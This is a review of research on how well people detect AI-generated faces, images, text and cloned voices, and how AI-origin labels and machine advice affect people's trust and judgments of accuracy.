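In some experiments, people have judged AI-made faces to be human more often than real ones. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported that people could not tell real faces from those made by StyleGAN2, a generator released in 2020. When Miller and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants had called 69.5% of the White AI faces human but only 52.2% of the White human faces, an effect they named hyperrealism. There was no such gap for non-White faces (50.5% of AI faces and 51.3% of human faces).

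A repeat of the test with 124 White participants in the United States used only the White faces. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real faces to be human, and their d′ was −0.49. A negative d′ means that people perceive a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it, so these participants would have beaten chance by reversing all their answers.

Participants were largely unaware of this. Those who mistook more AI faces for human tended to be more confident in their judgments of the AI faces (a correlation of 0.39). About half the participants had a negative d′ and were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

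Miller and colleagues traced the error to how people perceived the faces. This type of generator learns from many photographs and tends to reproduce their most common features, so its faces come out close to average. People who rated the portraits without being told about AI found the artificial faces better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones. Participants in the detection test took all three qualities as signs of a real person.

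The researchers also gave the ratings of 14 such qualities to a simple machine-learning program, which sorted the faces into real and artificial with 94% accuracy. So people's impressions of the faces contained most of the information they needed. The program had an advantage, since each rating was an average over 20 or more people and was therefore steadier than a single viewer's impression. But the main problem was that people drew the wrong conclusions from their impressions, trusting faces that seemed pleasantly ordinary when they should have been wary of them.

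Hyperrealism does not occur with every generator. In a 2026 study by Ivory and colleagues, participants showed the reverse, calling real faces real far more often than artificial ones. The artificial faces came from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The study also included faces of several ethnicities, while Miller and colleagues had tested only White faces, so the generator may not fully explain the difference.

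Newer generators do not always produce less convincing faces. The ChatGPT portraits that Kramer and colleagues tested, described in the previous section, gave a d′ of −0.50, almost the same as the StyleGAN2 faces. Hyperrealism probably depends on the generator, the choice of faces and the viewers, so a result from one set of images is weak evidence about another set.

People can also trust faces that look less like photographs. Alexis McGuire and colleagues report in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* that diffusion models produced less photo-realistic faces than older generators did. Yet participants in the same research rated AI faces as more trustworthy than real ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, participants could tell AI faces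 from human ones at a rate above chance but still found the AI faces more attractive, and their performance on one task was mostly unrelated to their performance on the others.

### Images with more in them than a face

People do considerably better with whole scenes. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) set up a public website where 50,444 people judged images in 2024. The main set contained 149 real photographs and 450 images generated by Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers chose the generated images from more than 3,000, leaving out any that looked artificial at first glance.

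Visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, even after the researchers removed the images that more than 90% of people got right. Those rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.35, well above the 0.85 for faces in Ivory and colleagues' experiment. Among visitors who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of the first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing.

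The website attracted people who wanted to test themselves and were probably keener and more practised than average. They also arrived expecting fakes, and called 63% of images fake at the start, although this tendency shrank after a few images.

Kamali and colleagues sort the faults that can give an AI image away into five kinds:

- Anatomical faults, such as extra fingers, a neck that is too long, or teeth that merge with the lips.
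- Faults of style, such as waxy skin, overly soft hair, or the dramatic look of a film still.
- Objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that melts into a jacket. Garbled lettering belongs here too.
- Violations of physics, such as shadows that fall in different directions or a reflection that faces the wrong way.
- Social and cultural mistakes, such as swimsuits at a funeral, or soldiers whose clothes are not part of their uniform.

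A busier picture has more places for such faults to appear. Visitors identified 72.7% of AI portraits, compared with 77.2% of full-length pictures of one person and 76.2% of posed groups. The tenth of images with the lowest accuracy included 16% of the portraits but only 3% of the posed groups. This helps explain why accuracy is so low in experiments with cropped faces.

Kamali and colleagues also found that display time affected accuracy. The website randomly limited the view to between 1 and 20 seconds on some trials. Ivory and colleagues had suggested that longer viewing might add little, because their participants beat chance after less than three seconds. That may be true for a plain portrait, where there is little to search, but an error such as slack guitar strings takes longer to find.

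Accuracy varied widely between images, from 32% to 99% for the AI images and from 28% to 92% for the photographs, so most visitors mistook at least one genuine photograph for an AI-made image. A real photograph rarely contains proof that it is real, and a viewer looking for faults can usually find something odd, such as a strange shadow.

People who notice a fault do not always suspect AI. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier study of deepfakes in which participants noticed the visual faults but rarely linked them to manipulation. A viewer might, for example, blame a blurred jawline on a bad connection.

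### Text

Pooled accuracy for text is 52%, the lowest of the four media, and readers have no visual cues such as skin or shadows to inspect. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023) found that participants could not identify which short self-descriptions, of the kind found in dating or job profiles, a language model had written. Participants took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but a language model can easily produce all three. Kamali and colleagues mention another faulty rule, associating grammatical errors with AI.

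Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer reported in 2025 that people who often use language models for their own writing are very good at recognising AI text. When five such people judged 300 non-fiction articles, their majority vote was wrong about only one. They relied on words that language models overuse and on broader qualities such as formality and lack of originality.

These readers meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trustworthy intuition. The texts contain real cues, and anyone who generates text with AI every day sees thousands of examples and knows where each came from. Most people have not had this training, and five experts voting together will also do better than one alone. The experts learned to recognise the style of AI text rather than errors in it.

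### Brain scans of people hearing cloned voices

People's brains might respond differently to fake voices even when they can't say which voices are fake. If so, a vague unease could have a valid basis that the standard test doesn't detect. Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, scanned the brains of 25 people who had learned to recognise four male German speakers. In each block of trials, participants heard a real recording of one speaker and then judged whether each of 12 further recordings came from the same man. The further recordings were real in some blocks and clones in others.

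Participants were right 87% of the time with real voices and 69% with clones. In the scans, the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was less active when participants tried to identify clones. Parts of the auditory cortex, which processes sound, were more active for clones, both in this task and in another where participants only had to compare the words.

These findings do not show that people unconsciously detect fakes. Participants were asked to recognise speakers, not to say whether a voice was artificial. Their answers were also less accurate for the clones, so the difference showed in their behaviour and not only in the brain scans. The researchers also measured differences between the cloned and real voices in timbre, speed and tiny fluctuations of pitch, and the auditory cortex may have been responding to those.

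The cloning method was also a simpler statistical technique than those used for current voice clones, and it left audible traces. A brain response to those traces might not occur with a better clone, and even if it did, the response need not produce a feeling the listener could use.

*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, found no stable gaze pattern that separates AI-made content from real content. The clearest trend was that telling them apart became harder as the content became more realistic. In one experiment it covers, telling participants to expect artificial faces changed their eye movements more consistently than the faces' actual origin did.

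### People with a talent for it

Some people are reliably better than others at spotting AI faces. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, built a test of 75 pairs, each showing one real face and one AI face for about a second and a half. A general ability to tell similar objects apart, such as two invented shapes or two birds of related species, was the best predictor of success, ahead of face recognition, intelligence and experience with AI. The researchers used an older generator because most people would have scored near chance on newer faces, leaving few differences to measure.

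UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching real faces, have a modest advantage in telling AI faces from real ones. Some ordinary participants did better than some super-recognisers.

Experience did matter for text, at least among heavy users of language models. This may be because they learn from text whose origin they know, while people who have seen many AI faces online have seldom found out which faces were AI-made.

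### Whether training adds skill or only suspicion

Researchers have tried to teach people to detect fakes, and pooled averages suggest that this helps somewhat. Diel and colleagues put accuracy at 65.1% with assistance, but that figure covers detection software and exaggerated versions of the fakes as well as training. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed the same kind of attempts in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found mixed results.

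Trained people may catch more fakes only because they have become more suspicious in general. Ivory and colleagues mention that training in McGuire and colleagues' research made people more sceptical but no better at classifying faces.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. They used faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Some participants first had about five minutes of training. They saw examples of typical faults, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth, and judged ten faces with feedback.

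Ordinary participants caught 31% of the artificial faces without training, and a separate group caught 51% after training. Their d′ rose only from −0.49 to −0.07, which is close to chance, because the trained group also called about half of the real faces fake. Training removed the hyperrealism effect and the leaning towards "real", but left ordinary participants guessing. Super-recognisers' d′ rose from 0.02 to 0.74, so training did help them tell artificial faces from real ones.

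Gray and colleagues also asked participants to pick the artificial face from a pair, a test in which a general increase in suspicion has no effect on the score. Super-recognisers chose correctly 64% of the time with training and 54% without it, while ordinary participants did so 48% of the time with training and 42% without it. Training therefore made people somewhat more sensitive to the difference, but five minutes of it did not make ordinary people useful detectors.

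Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* by directing people's attention to the overall impressions that Miller and colleagues had studied, instead of having them search for faults. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) lists six: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen before, and average accuracy nearly doubled. After the training, participants' confidence also began to match their performance.

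Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at around 50% or lower, so these participants began no better than chance. The training probably worked in part by teaching them to treat a symmetrical, well-proportioned face as a reason for doubt rather than a sign that the face was real. If so, the result is encouraging for felt distrust, because people already had the relevant impressions and only needed to learn how to interpret them.

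The improvement may also last for a while. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments, with 661 people in total, on training that combined instructions about useful features with practice on examples. Trained people told real faces from artificial ones at a rate above chance, while untrained people stayed below it. The trained group was still above chance 20 days later.

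All of these successes involve StyleGAN faces, and Dawel's team does not yet know whether its training works with other generators. Miller and colleagues warn that people who learn to use particular features may become overconfident once the technology changes and those features no longer apply.

### Why spotting origin is not spotting error

Spotting AI images would protect people from false claims only to the extent that AI images accompany false claims. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, come closer than most detection research to measuring this protection, because their participants judged whether headlines were true. They showed 212 people in the United States 40 image-headline pairs about subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters. Participants rated how realistic each image looked before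 they saw its headline, and later rated how strongly they believed the headline on a scale from 0 to 10.

People believed a false headline more when the image with it looked more realistic, and each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 more points of belief. Belief was also higher when the image seemed to provide strong evidence for the headline. Fake-looking images therefore made people more doubtful of false claims, but convincing images removed that protection, and image generators keep producing more convincing ones.

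Looking closely at the images seemed to help a little. Average belief in the false headlines was 4.14 in the main experiment, where participants rated the images first, and 4.41 in a separate group of 150 people who did not. Belief in the true headlines was almost the same in both groups, so the difference reflected better discernment rather than general suspicion. Guo and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because they compared two separate experiments.

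The experiment can't show whether people were recognizing false headlines or artificial images, because all 20 AI images came with false headlines and all 20 real photographs came with true ones. A participant who knew nothing about the events but disbelieved any headline next to an artificial-looking picture would have seemed good at spotting false news. Outside the experiment, the same person would believe a caption claiming that a real photograph of an old flood was taken yesterday, and would reject an accurate article about volcanoes because it had an AI illustration.

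To estimate the size of the problem, suppose a reader suspects 57% of AI-made posts and 26% of human-made ones, the rates at which Ivory and colleagues' participants called faces fake. The reader sees 1,000 posts, half of them AI-made, and judges them only by how they look. Assume also that 30% of the AI-made posts and 10% of the human-made ones are false.

The reader will suspect 285 AI-made posts and 130 human-made ones. About 99 of those 415 posts (24%) are false, compared with 20% of all the posts. In this example, AI-made posts are three times as likely to be false as human-made ones, and the reader is fairly good at recognising AI-made posts, but the reader's d′ for error is only about 0.25. With the same suspicions, it would be about 0.8 if every AI-made post were false and every human-made post true, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

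## Experiments that label content as AI-generated

Labels let readers know where content came from without guessing from how it looks. In a labelling experiment, everyone sees the same text or picture. The researchers tell some people that an AI system made it, and tell the others that a person did or tell them nothing. Only the stated origin differs, so any gap between the groups' ratings reflects what they think of AI as a source, rather than flaws such as clumsy wording or waxy skin in a picture.

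As with eeriness, a labeling experiment can show whether distrust tracks error only if it includes both true and false items. The added distrust tracks error if the label lowers ratings of false items more than ratings of true ones. An equal drop means only that readers have become more doubtful.

In most of these experiments, participants judge how accurate an item is, not how uneasy it makes them, so the results measure felt distrust only as far as it affects that judgment.

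### The size of the penalty

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) used an unusually good sample of 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits people at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024 the participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

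The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning about the policy. It didn't change their concern about misinformation in general or their support for the policy, which is a rough sign of whether labels reduce persuasion.

Some participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. This weakened the penalty, although Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. Many people knew little about generative AI at the time, so some of the penalty may have been a reaction to unfamiliar technology. The experiment used only one article, so it couldn't test whether the distrust tracked error.

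In *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) showed 4,034 Americans real headlines that a fact-checking site had rated as plainly true or plainly false, and attributed them to either a human reporter or an "AI reporter". In the first experiment, each person saw only one kind of attribution. The AI attribution lowered perceived accuracy on a four-point scale by 0.068 points for true headlines and 0.085 for false ones, and the gap between these reductions was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, each person saw both kinds of attribution, and the reductions were 0.140 for true headlines and 0.143 for false ones.

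The label therefore worsened people's judgments of true headlines by almost exactly as much as it improved their judgments of false ones. Participants were also poor at telling true headlines from false ones to begin with. In the first experiment, true headlines averaged 2.72 and false ones 2.41.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) also varied the real origin of the headlines. Their first study used 16 news stories, half true and half false, each with its original headline and a ChatGPT version. Nearly 2,000 Americans rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw a mixture in which half of the human headlines were wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

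Labelling AI headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. Putting the same label on human headlines lowered their ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. The drop was also similar for true and false headlines, so it depended on the label rather than on whether the story was true or who wrote it. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions of the same stories.

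Penalties on perceived accuracy are small in all three papers, once the different scales are taken into account:

| Experiment | Scale | Fall in perceived accuracy | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, one kind of label per person | 1–4 | 0.076 | 2.5% |
| Longoni and colleagues, both kinds of label | 1–4 | 0.145 | 4.8% |
| Altay and Gilardi, first study | 1–6 | 0.21 | 4.2% |
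| Altay and Gilardi, second study | 1–6 | 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1–5 | 0.163 | 4.1% |

For comparison, in Altay and Gilardi's first study, true headlines without labels scored 1.32 points higher than false ones, and labeling false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 0.56. Readers do not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

### What readers take the label to mean

Altay and Gilardi ran their second study, with about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, to find out why the label lowers ratings. They gave some participants one of three definitions of "AI-generated". In the weakest, a journalist had written the article and AI had polished its style. In the middle one, AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strongest, AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

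The label had no significant effect on people who read the weak or middle definition. With the strong definition, it lowered ratings by 0.08 points, close to the 0.10-point drop when participants got no definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see a label without a definition assume full automation, which the researchers consider uncommon at major news organisations. The strong definition changed both the choice of topic and the writing, so the study can't separate their effects. Participants' own answers suggest that the writing mattered more.

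If this explanation is right, readers distrust the headlines because they assume no editor checked them. That is more sensible than a dislike of machines, since an unchecked article probably does contain more mistakes. But the readers did not know whether anyone had checked these headlines, and they penalised the accurate ones too.

### Effects on content without an AI label

Labels can also affect trust in unlabelled content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people judge true and false claims in news posts, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims shown with them, but also made people more hesitant about the true claims. It also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, perhaps because a missing label looked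 like approval. Altay and Gilardi tested for the same side effect with headlines and found no significant effect.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that at first looks like distrust that tracks error. After a brief introduction to logical fallacies, 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but each participant saw either the same kind of label on every comment or no labels at all.

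The labels did not affect ratings of sound comments, which averaged 3.84 out of 5. Fallacious comments scored 3.35 with a human label and 2.53 with an AI label, so readers who thought they were reading AI text were much better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

However, the fallacious comments scored 2.40 with no label. Compared with that baseline, the AI label did not make readers more sensitive to the fallacies, and the human label made them less sensitive. People who believed that a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically. The result is therefore better evidence of misplaced trust in people than of useful distrust of AI.

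It also doesn't fit well with the headline experiments. Altay and Gilardi think people assume unlabelled headlines are human-written, but Nahar and colleagues' unlabelled group behaved like the AI group. The human label's effect was nearly one point, several times larger than any penalty in the table above. Repeating the experiment would be valuable.

### A label that raised belief in false posts

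In most of these experiments, an AI label lowers belief or does not change it. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that a label could also raise belief in false posts. They recruited 433 people in China to rate eight short posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked, about topics such as food that causes cancer and the prevention of eye disease. Each post appeared at random either with no label or under a red notice that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

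True posts scored 0.209 points lower on a five-point scale with the AI label than without it, while false posts scored higher with the label. The label's effect differed significantly between true and false posts (interaction F = 213.91, p < 0.001).

The size of the increase for false posts is less clear. Lin and Zhang report a coefficient of −0.922, but they state it relative to labelled true posts, so it doesn't directly measure the label's effect on false posts. If it is the model's interaction term, the label raised belief in false posts by 0.922 − 0.209 = 0.713 points. The gap in belief between true and false posts would then have shrunk by 0.922 points, and the label would have made readers considerably worse at telling them apart.

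Lin and Zhang suggest that the label brought two stereotypes to mind. People may see AI as objective, which would help a false post that sounds factual, and as cold and unaccountable, which would hurt a true post that depends on good explanation. Lin and Zhang add that public attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West. The experiment did not test either idea.

There is a simpler possibility, which comes from how they chose the posts. In a trial with 50 people, they kept true posts only if these scored above 3.5 for credibility, and false posts only if they scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Every true post therefore started near the top of the scale and every false one near the bottom. Now suppose that the label only makes readers less sure of their own reading, so that they move each rating part of the way towards some middle value:

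new rating = old rating + k × (middle value − old rating)

Here k is the fraction of the distance to the middle value that ratings move. If true posts start at 4, false posts start at 2, the middle value is 3, and k is 0.2, then true posts fall to 3.8 and false posts rise to 2.2. The ratings move in opposite directions even though readers respond only to how credible each post already seemed.

A pull towards exactly 3 would move both kinds of post by the same amount, but in the estimates above, false posts moved more than true ones. A middle value of about 3.5 and a k of about 0.46 would reproduce those estimates, with true posts falling from 4 to 3.79 and false posts rising from 2 to 2.71. This might happen if readers thought AI posts were fairly reliable in general and let that opinion replace part of their own judgment. Two adjustable numbers can always be made to fit two results, so the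 fit is not evidence that readers did this, but the experiment can't rule it out.

Lin and Zhang checked whether individual posts were responsible for the result and found no sign of it. Their check can't settle whether the label makes false posts more believable or pulls all ratings towards the middle, because no false post in the set was convincing and no true post was doubtful. An experiment that included both kinds could, since the first effect should raise belief in a convincing false post and the second should lower it.

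The more negative participants' attitudes to AI were, the more the label lowered their belief in true posts about both food and disease (coefficients of −0.205 and −0.175). Negative attitudes also weakened the label's tendency to raise belief in false posts about food (−0.523), though the label still raised it slightly among people who disliked AI. Negative attitudes did not significantly change the label's effect on belief in false posts about disease (−0.052).

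### Faces described as artificial

A label can also change how people see a face. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) showed 30 people genuine photographs of faces, each after the word "REAL" or "FAKE", and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Participants rated each expression from 1 (very negative) to 101 (very positive).

Participants gave smiles an average rating of 74.97 when they believed them to be real and 73.12 when they believed them to be fake. They also took slightly longer to rate the supposedly fake ones. The label made no significant difference for angry or neutral faces. Some early brain responses distinguished smiles from neutral expressions only when the faces were supposedly real, but the direct test of that difference was not significant, so the ratings are firmer evidence than the brain responses.

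A difference of less than two points on a 101-point scale is tiny. The pattern is still interesting because, if it holds for other material, a label would weaken the effect of a fake image of a friendly politician but not of a furious one. Distrust would then protect people least from the images most likely to frighten them or turn them against someone.

In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 participants AI and human faces with a correct label of their origin, a wrong one or none. The brain responses they measured were the same for AI and human faces. Faces with a label, correct or wrong, produced a stronger early response than unlabelled faces. Researchers associate this response with noticing something unexpected. Wrongly labelled faces also produced a stronger later response than unlabelled ones, as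 if people were looking again.

People can't react to a wrong label, as in the second response, unless something about the face contradicts it. Mitrevska and colleagues deliberately chose AI faces that an earlier group of 169 people had recognised as artificial, which may be why participants noticed the clash. A third response, which varies with how emotionally significant a picture is to the viewer, did not change with the label. The label therefore affected attention, but the brain recordings showed no sign that it made the faces feel more unpleasant.

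### Suspicion without a label

Outside experiments, content often has no label, and people only suspect that AI was involved. In Shen and colleagues' study of online posts, suspicion and disbelief went together, but the disbelief may have come first, since participants also suspected AI when a story seemed untrue.

Research on art has the same problem. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who see pictures without labels tend to credit the ones they like to human artists, whoever made them. They may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may assume that anything they like is human work. Only an experiment that changes either what people believe about the maker or how much they like the picture can show which. Likewise, readers may accuse a book of being AI-written because it disappointed them.

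Suspicion also doesn't always reduce people's willingness to share. Shen and colleagues compared two sets of 50 posts that participants were about equally sure had come from AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share averaged 0.65 for one set and 0.05 for the other. The posts people were more willing to share had more emotional force, seemed more trustworthy and had pictures that better matched their text. These qualities make a post persuasive, but someone who takes care can give a false post all of them.

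### When a uniform discount is reasonable

A reader who trusts all labelled content a little less can defend the habit without claiming any ability to spot errors. If labelled content is wrong more often than other content, then the label is evidence, and ignoring it would be a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far this defence goes. In terms of odds it is:

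odds that a post is true after reading it = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence in the text

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common such a text is among true posts than among false ones. Suppose that 80% of unlabelled posts are true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that only 60% of labelled posts are, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The reader then gets these results:

| How the post reads | Chance that it is true, unlabelled | Chance that it is true, labelled |
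|---|---|---|
| Convincing (four times more common among true posts) | 94% | 86% |
| Neutral (equally common among both) | 80% | 60% |
| Doubtful (four times more common among false posts) | 50% | 27% |

The label lowers the reader's estimate for every post that carries it, including the true ones, and this is the correct response to the evidence. It doesn't change how the labelled posts rank against each other, so the reader is no better at finding the false ones among them. But the label does help across the whole feed. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled posts, someone who distrusted every labelled post and no others would catch 40 of the 60 false posts and reject 60 of the 140 true ones. Their d′ for error would be about 0.61 over all 200 posts and zero among the labelled ones.

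Discounting posts labelled as AI-generated is justified only if they are more likely to be false than unlabelled ones. In labelling experiments they are not, because researchers attach the labels at random, but participants have no way of knowing that and bring their expectations from elsewhere.

Those expectations could be modest. If ratings are roughly like probabilities, penalties of 2.5% to 5% of the scale would be about right for readers who met labelled content that was false 2.5 to 5 percentage points more often than other content. Altay and Gilardi wrote in 2024 that there was no conclusive evidence that AI-generated content is inherently more likely to be harmful. "AI-generated" also covers very different things, from automated earthquake bulletins to websites that invent celebrity deaths, so no single discount could suit them all.

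People seem to vary somewhat in how much they discount AI content. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* reviews older research on automated news, much of it about weather, earthquakes and finance, where a program mostly turns figures into sentences. Readers thought the automated text less credible in some of those studies, equally credible in others, and more credible in a few. A reader who expected few errors in an automated weather forecast would be right to discount it little or not at all.

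Other variations are harder to defend in this way. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Describing the profiles as AI-written lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. The penalty that Longoni and colleagues found for headlines attributed to AI was nearly twice as large when people saw both kinds of attribution. A headline's truth does not depend on what appears next to it. A mixed set may draw attention to the label, or make people feel they should treat the two kinds differently.

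The defence also cannot explain Lin and Zhang's result, in which labels made true posts less believable and false posts more believable. A reader who thinks AI posts are more often wrong should find every labelled post less believable, whether it is true or false, and a reader who thinks they are unusually accurate should find every one more believable. No single view of AI's error rate can therefore produce both effects.

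To produce that pattern, the label must have changed how much weight readers gave to the text itself. GPT-4 had written the unlabelled posts too, so the text was just as informative with the label as without it, and readers who gave it less weight because of the label lost useful information. Even if AI writes truth and nonsense in the same confident style, that would not justify giving labelled text less weight, because it would apply equally to the unlabelled posts.

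### Objections that are not about error

Distrust may be an objection to how somebody did their work, whereas all this assumes that it is a prediction about mistakes. For example, a widow who learns that a friend used ChatGPT to write her a condolence letter will hardly feel better on hearing that the letter has no factual errors.

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied trust in people who admit to using AI, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell by 16%, 18% and 20% in three of the settings, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Different wordings did not prevent the fall, and neither did making disclosure compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall to a loss of legitimacy, meaning people no longer see the work as done in a proper and accepted way.

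Two of their results suggest that expecting errors does not fully explain the penalty. The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI highly accurate, but it did not disappear. They also report, in a passage quoted on an academic blog (Glessmer, 2025), that people trusted a person who disclosed using AI even less than an AI system that did the same task alone. If people were worried only about the machine's mistakes, adding a human who might catch some of them should not have lowered their trust.

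The two researchers looked more closely at legitimacy in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Those who learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT trusted him less, with a score of 2.38 compared with 2.81 in the other group (p = 0.03). They also saw his behaviour as less typical, less committed to the job and less authentic, and a statistical model linked these impressions to the loss of trust. The letter was the same for both groups, and its accuracy was not at issue.

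This follow-up does not rule out a role for expected errors. The researchers left competence out of the model because using AI could make a manager seem either more or less capable. In written interviews about a manager who used ChatGPT to screen job applicants, some people mentioned mistakes. One said the practice "seems lazy and like it would be prone to errors", and another called ChatGPT unreliable. Schilke and Reimann list both remarks as examples of concern about commitment. They also defined the three kinds of legitimacy for participants before asking about each, which probably influenced the answers.

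Worries about accountability are partly worries about error, because a text that nobody has to answer for is less likely to have been checked and so is riskier to rely on. This would explain why the penalty Altay and Gilardi found disappeared when a journalist had written the article or supplied its sources. But an objection about effort or sincerity can be reasonable even if the text has no errors, so it isn't mistaken just because it doesn't track error.

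Caring about a writer's effort becomes a mistake when it affects people's answers to a question about facts. Participants in the headline experiments were asked whether the headline was accurate, not whether the writer had made an effort, and they rated true headlines as less accurate because of a label. Researchers could test how much of this distrust comes from expected errors by telling people that independent checkers had confirmed every fact in a labelled article. If those people still trusted it less, fear of factual mistakes would be an unlikely reason.

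## Experiments on rejecting and accepting machine advice

A reader can rate an AI-labelled article as less accurate and still act on it. Researchers who study advice therefore measure what people do with a machine's answer, often with money at stake.

### The judge-advisor design

In the judge-advisor design, a participant (the judge) answers a question, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. The researchers calculate how far the judge moved towards the advice:

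weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, and she changes her answer to 153. She has moved 10 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the advice, so her "weight on advice" is 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

This number measures how much the judge relied on the advice, but not whether she was right to. If the man really weighs 164 pounds, she should have moved further toward the advice. If he weighs 140, the advice increased her error from 3 pounds to 13. Her weight on advice is 0.5 in both cases. If distrust tracked error, judges would give less weight to bad advice than to good advice.

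For questions with only a few possible answers, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts how often people change their answers after seeing advice. Switching from a right answer to wrong advice is over-reliance, and switching from a wrong answer to right advice is correct reliance. If a person's first answer matches the advice, there is no way to tell whether they relied on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that is close to tracking, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

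Answering a question before seeing advice may itself protect people if the advice is bad. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question may therefore rely on it more than a judge in these experiments, who answers first.

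### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known evidence that people reject good machine advice comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which concerns statistical models that make forecasts from a handful of figures. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates.

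Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by the model, made 15 of their own, or did both, and learned the student's true ranking after each one. The rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. The choice applied to all ten, so they could not accept some of the model's forecasts and reject others.

The model was more accurate in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they judged students, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. They too were less likely to choose it, significantly so in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

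In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. People who saw their own larger errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. People who had seen both forecasters expected about 16, which was much closer but still too high. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls the expectation that machines will be flawless the "perfect automation schema", and argues that it makes people take any error as a sign of basic inadequacy.

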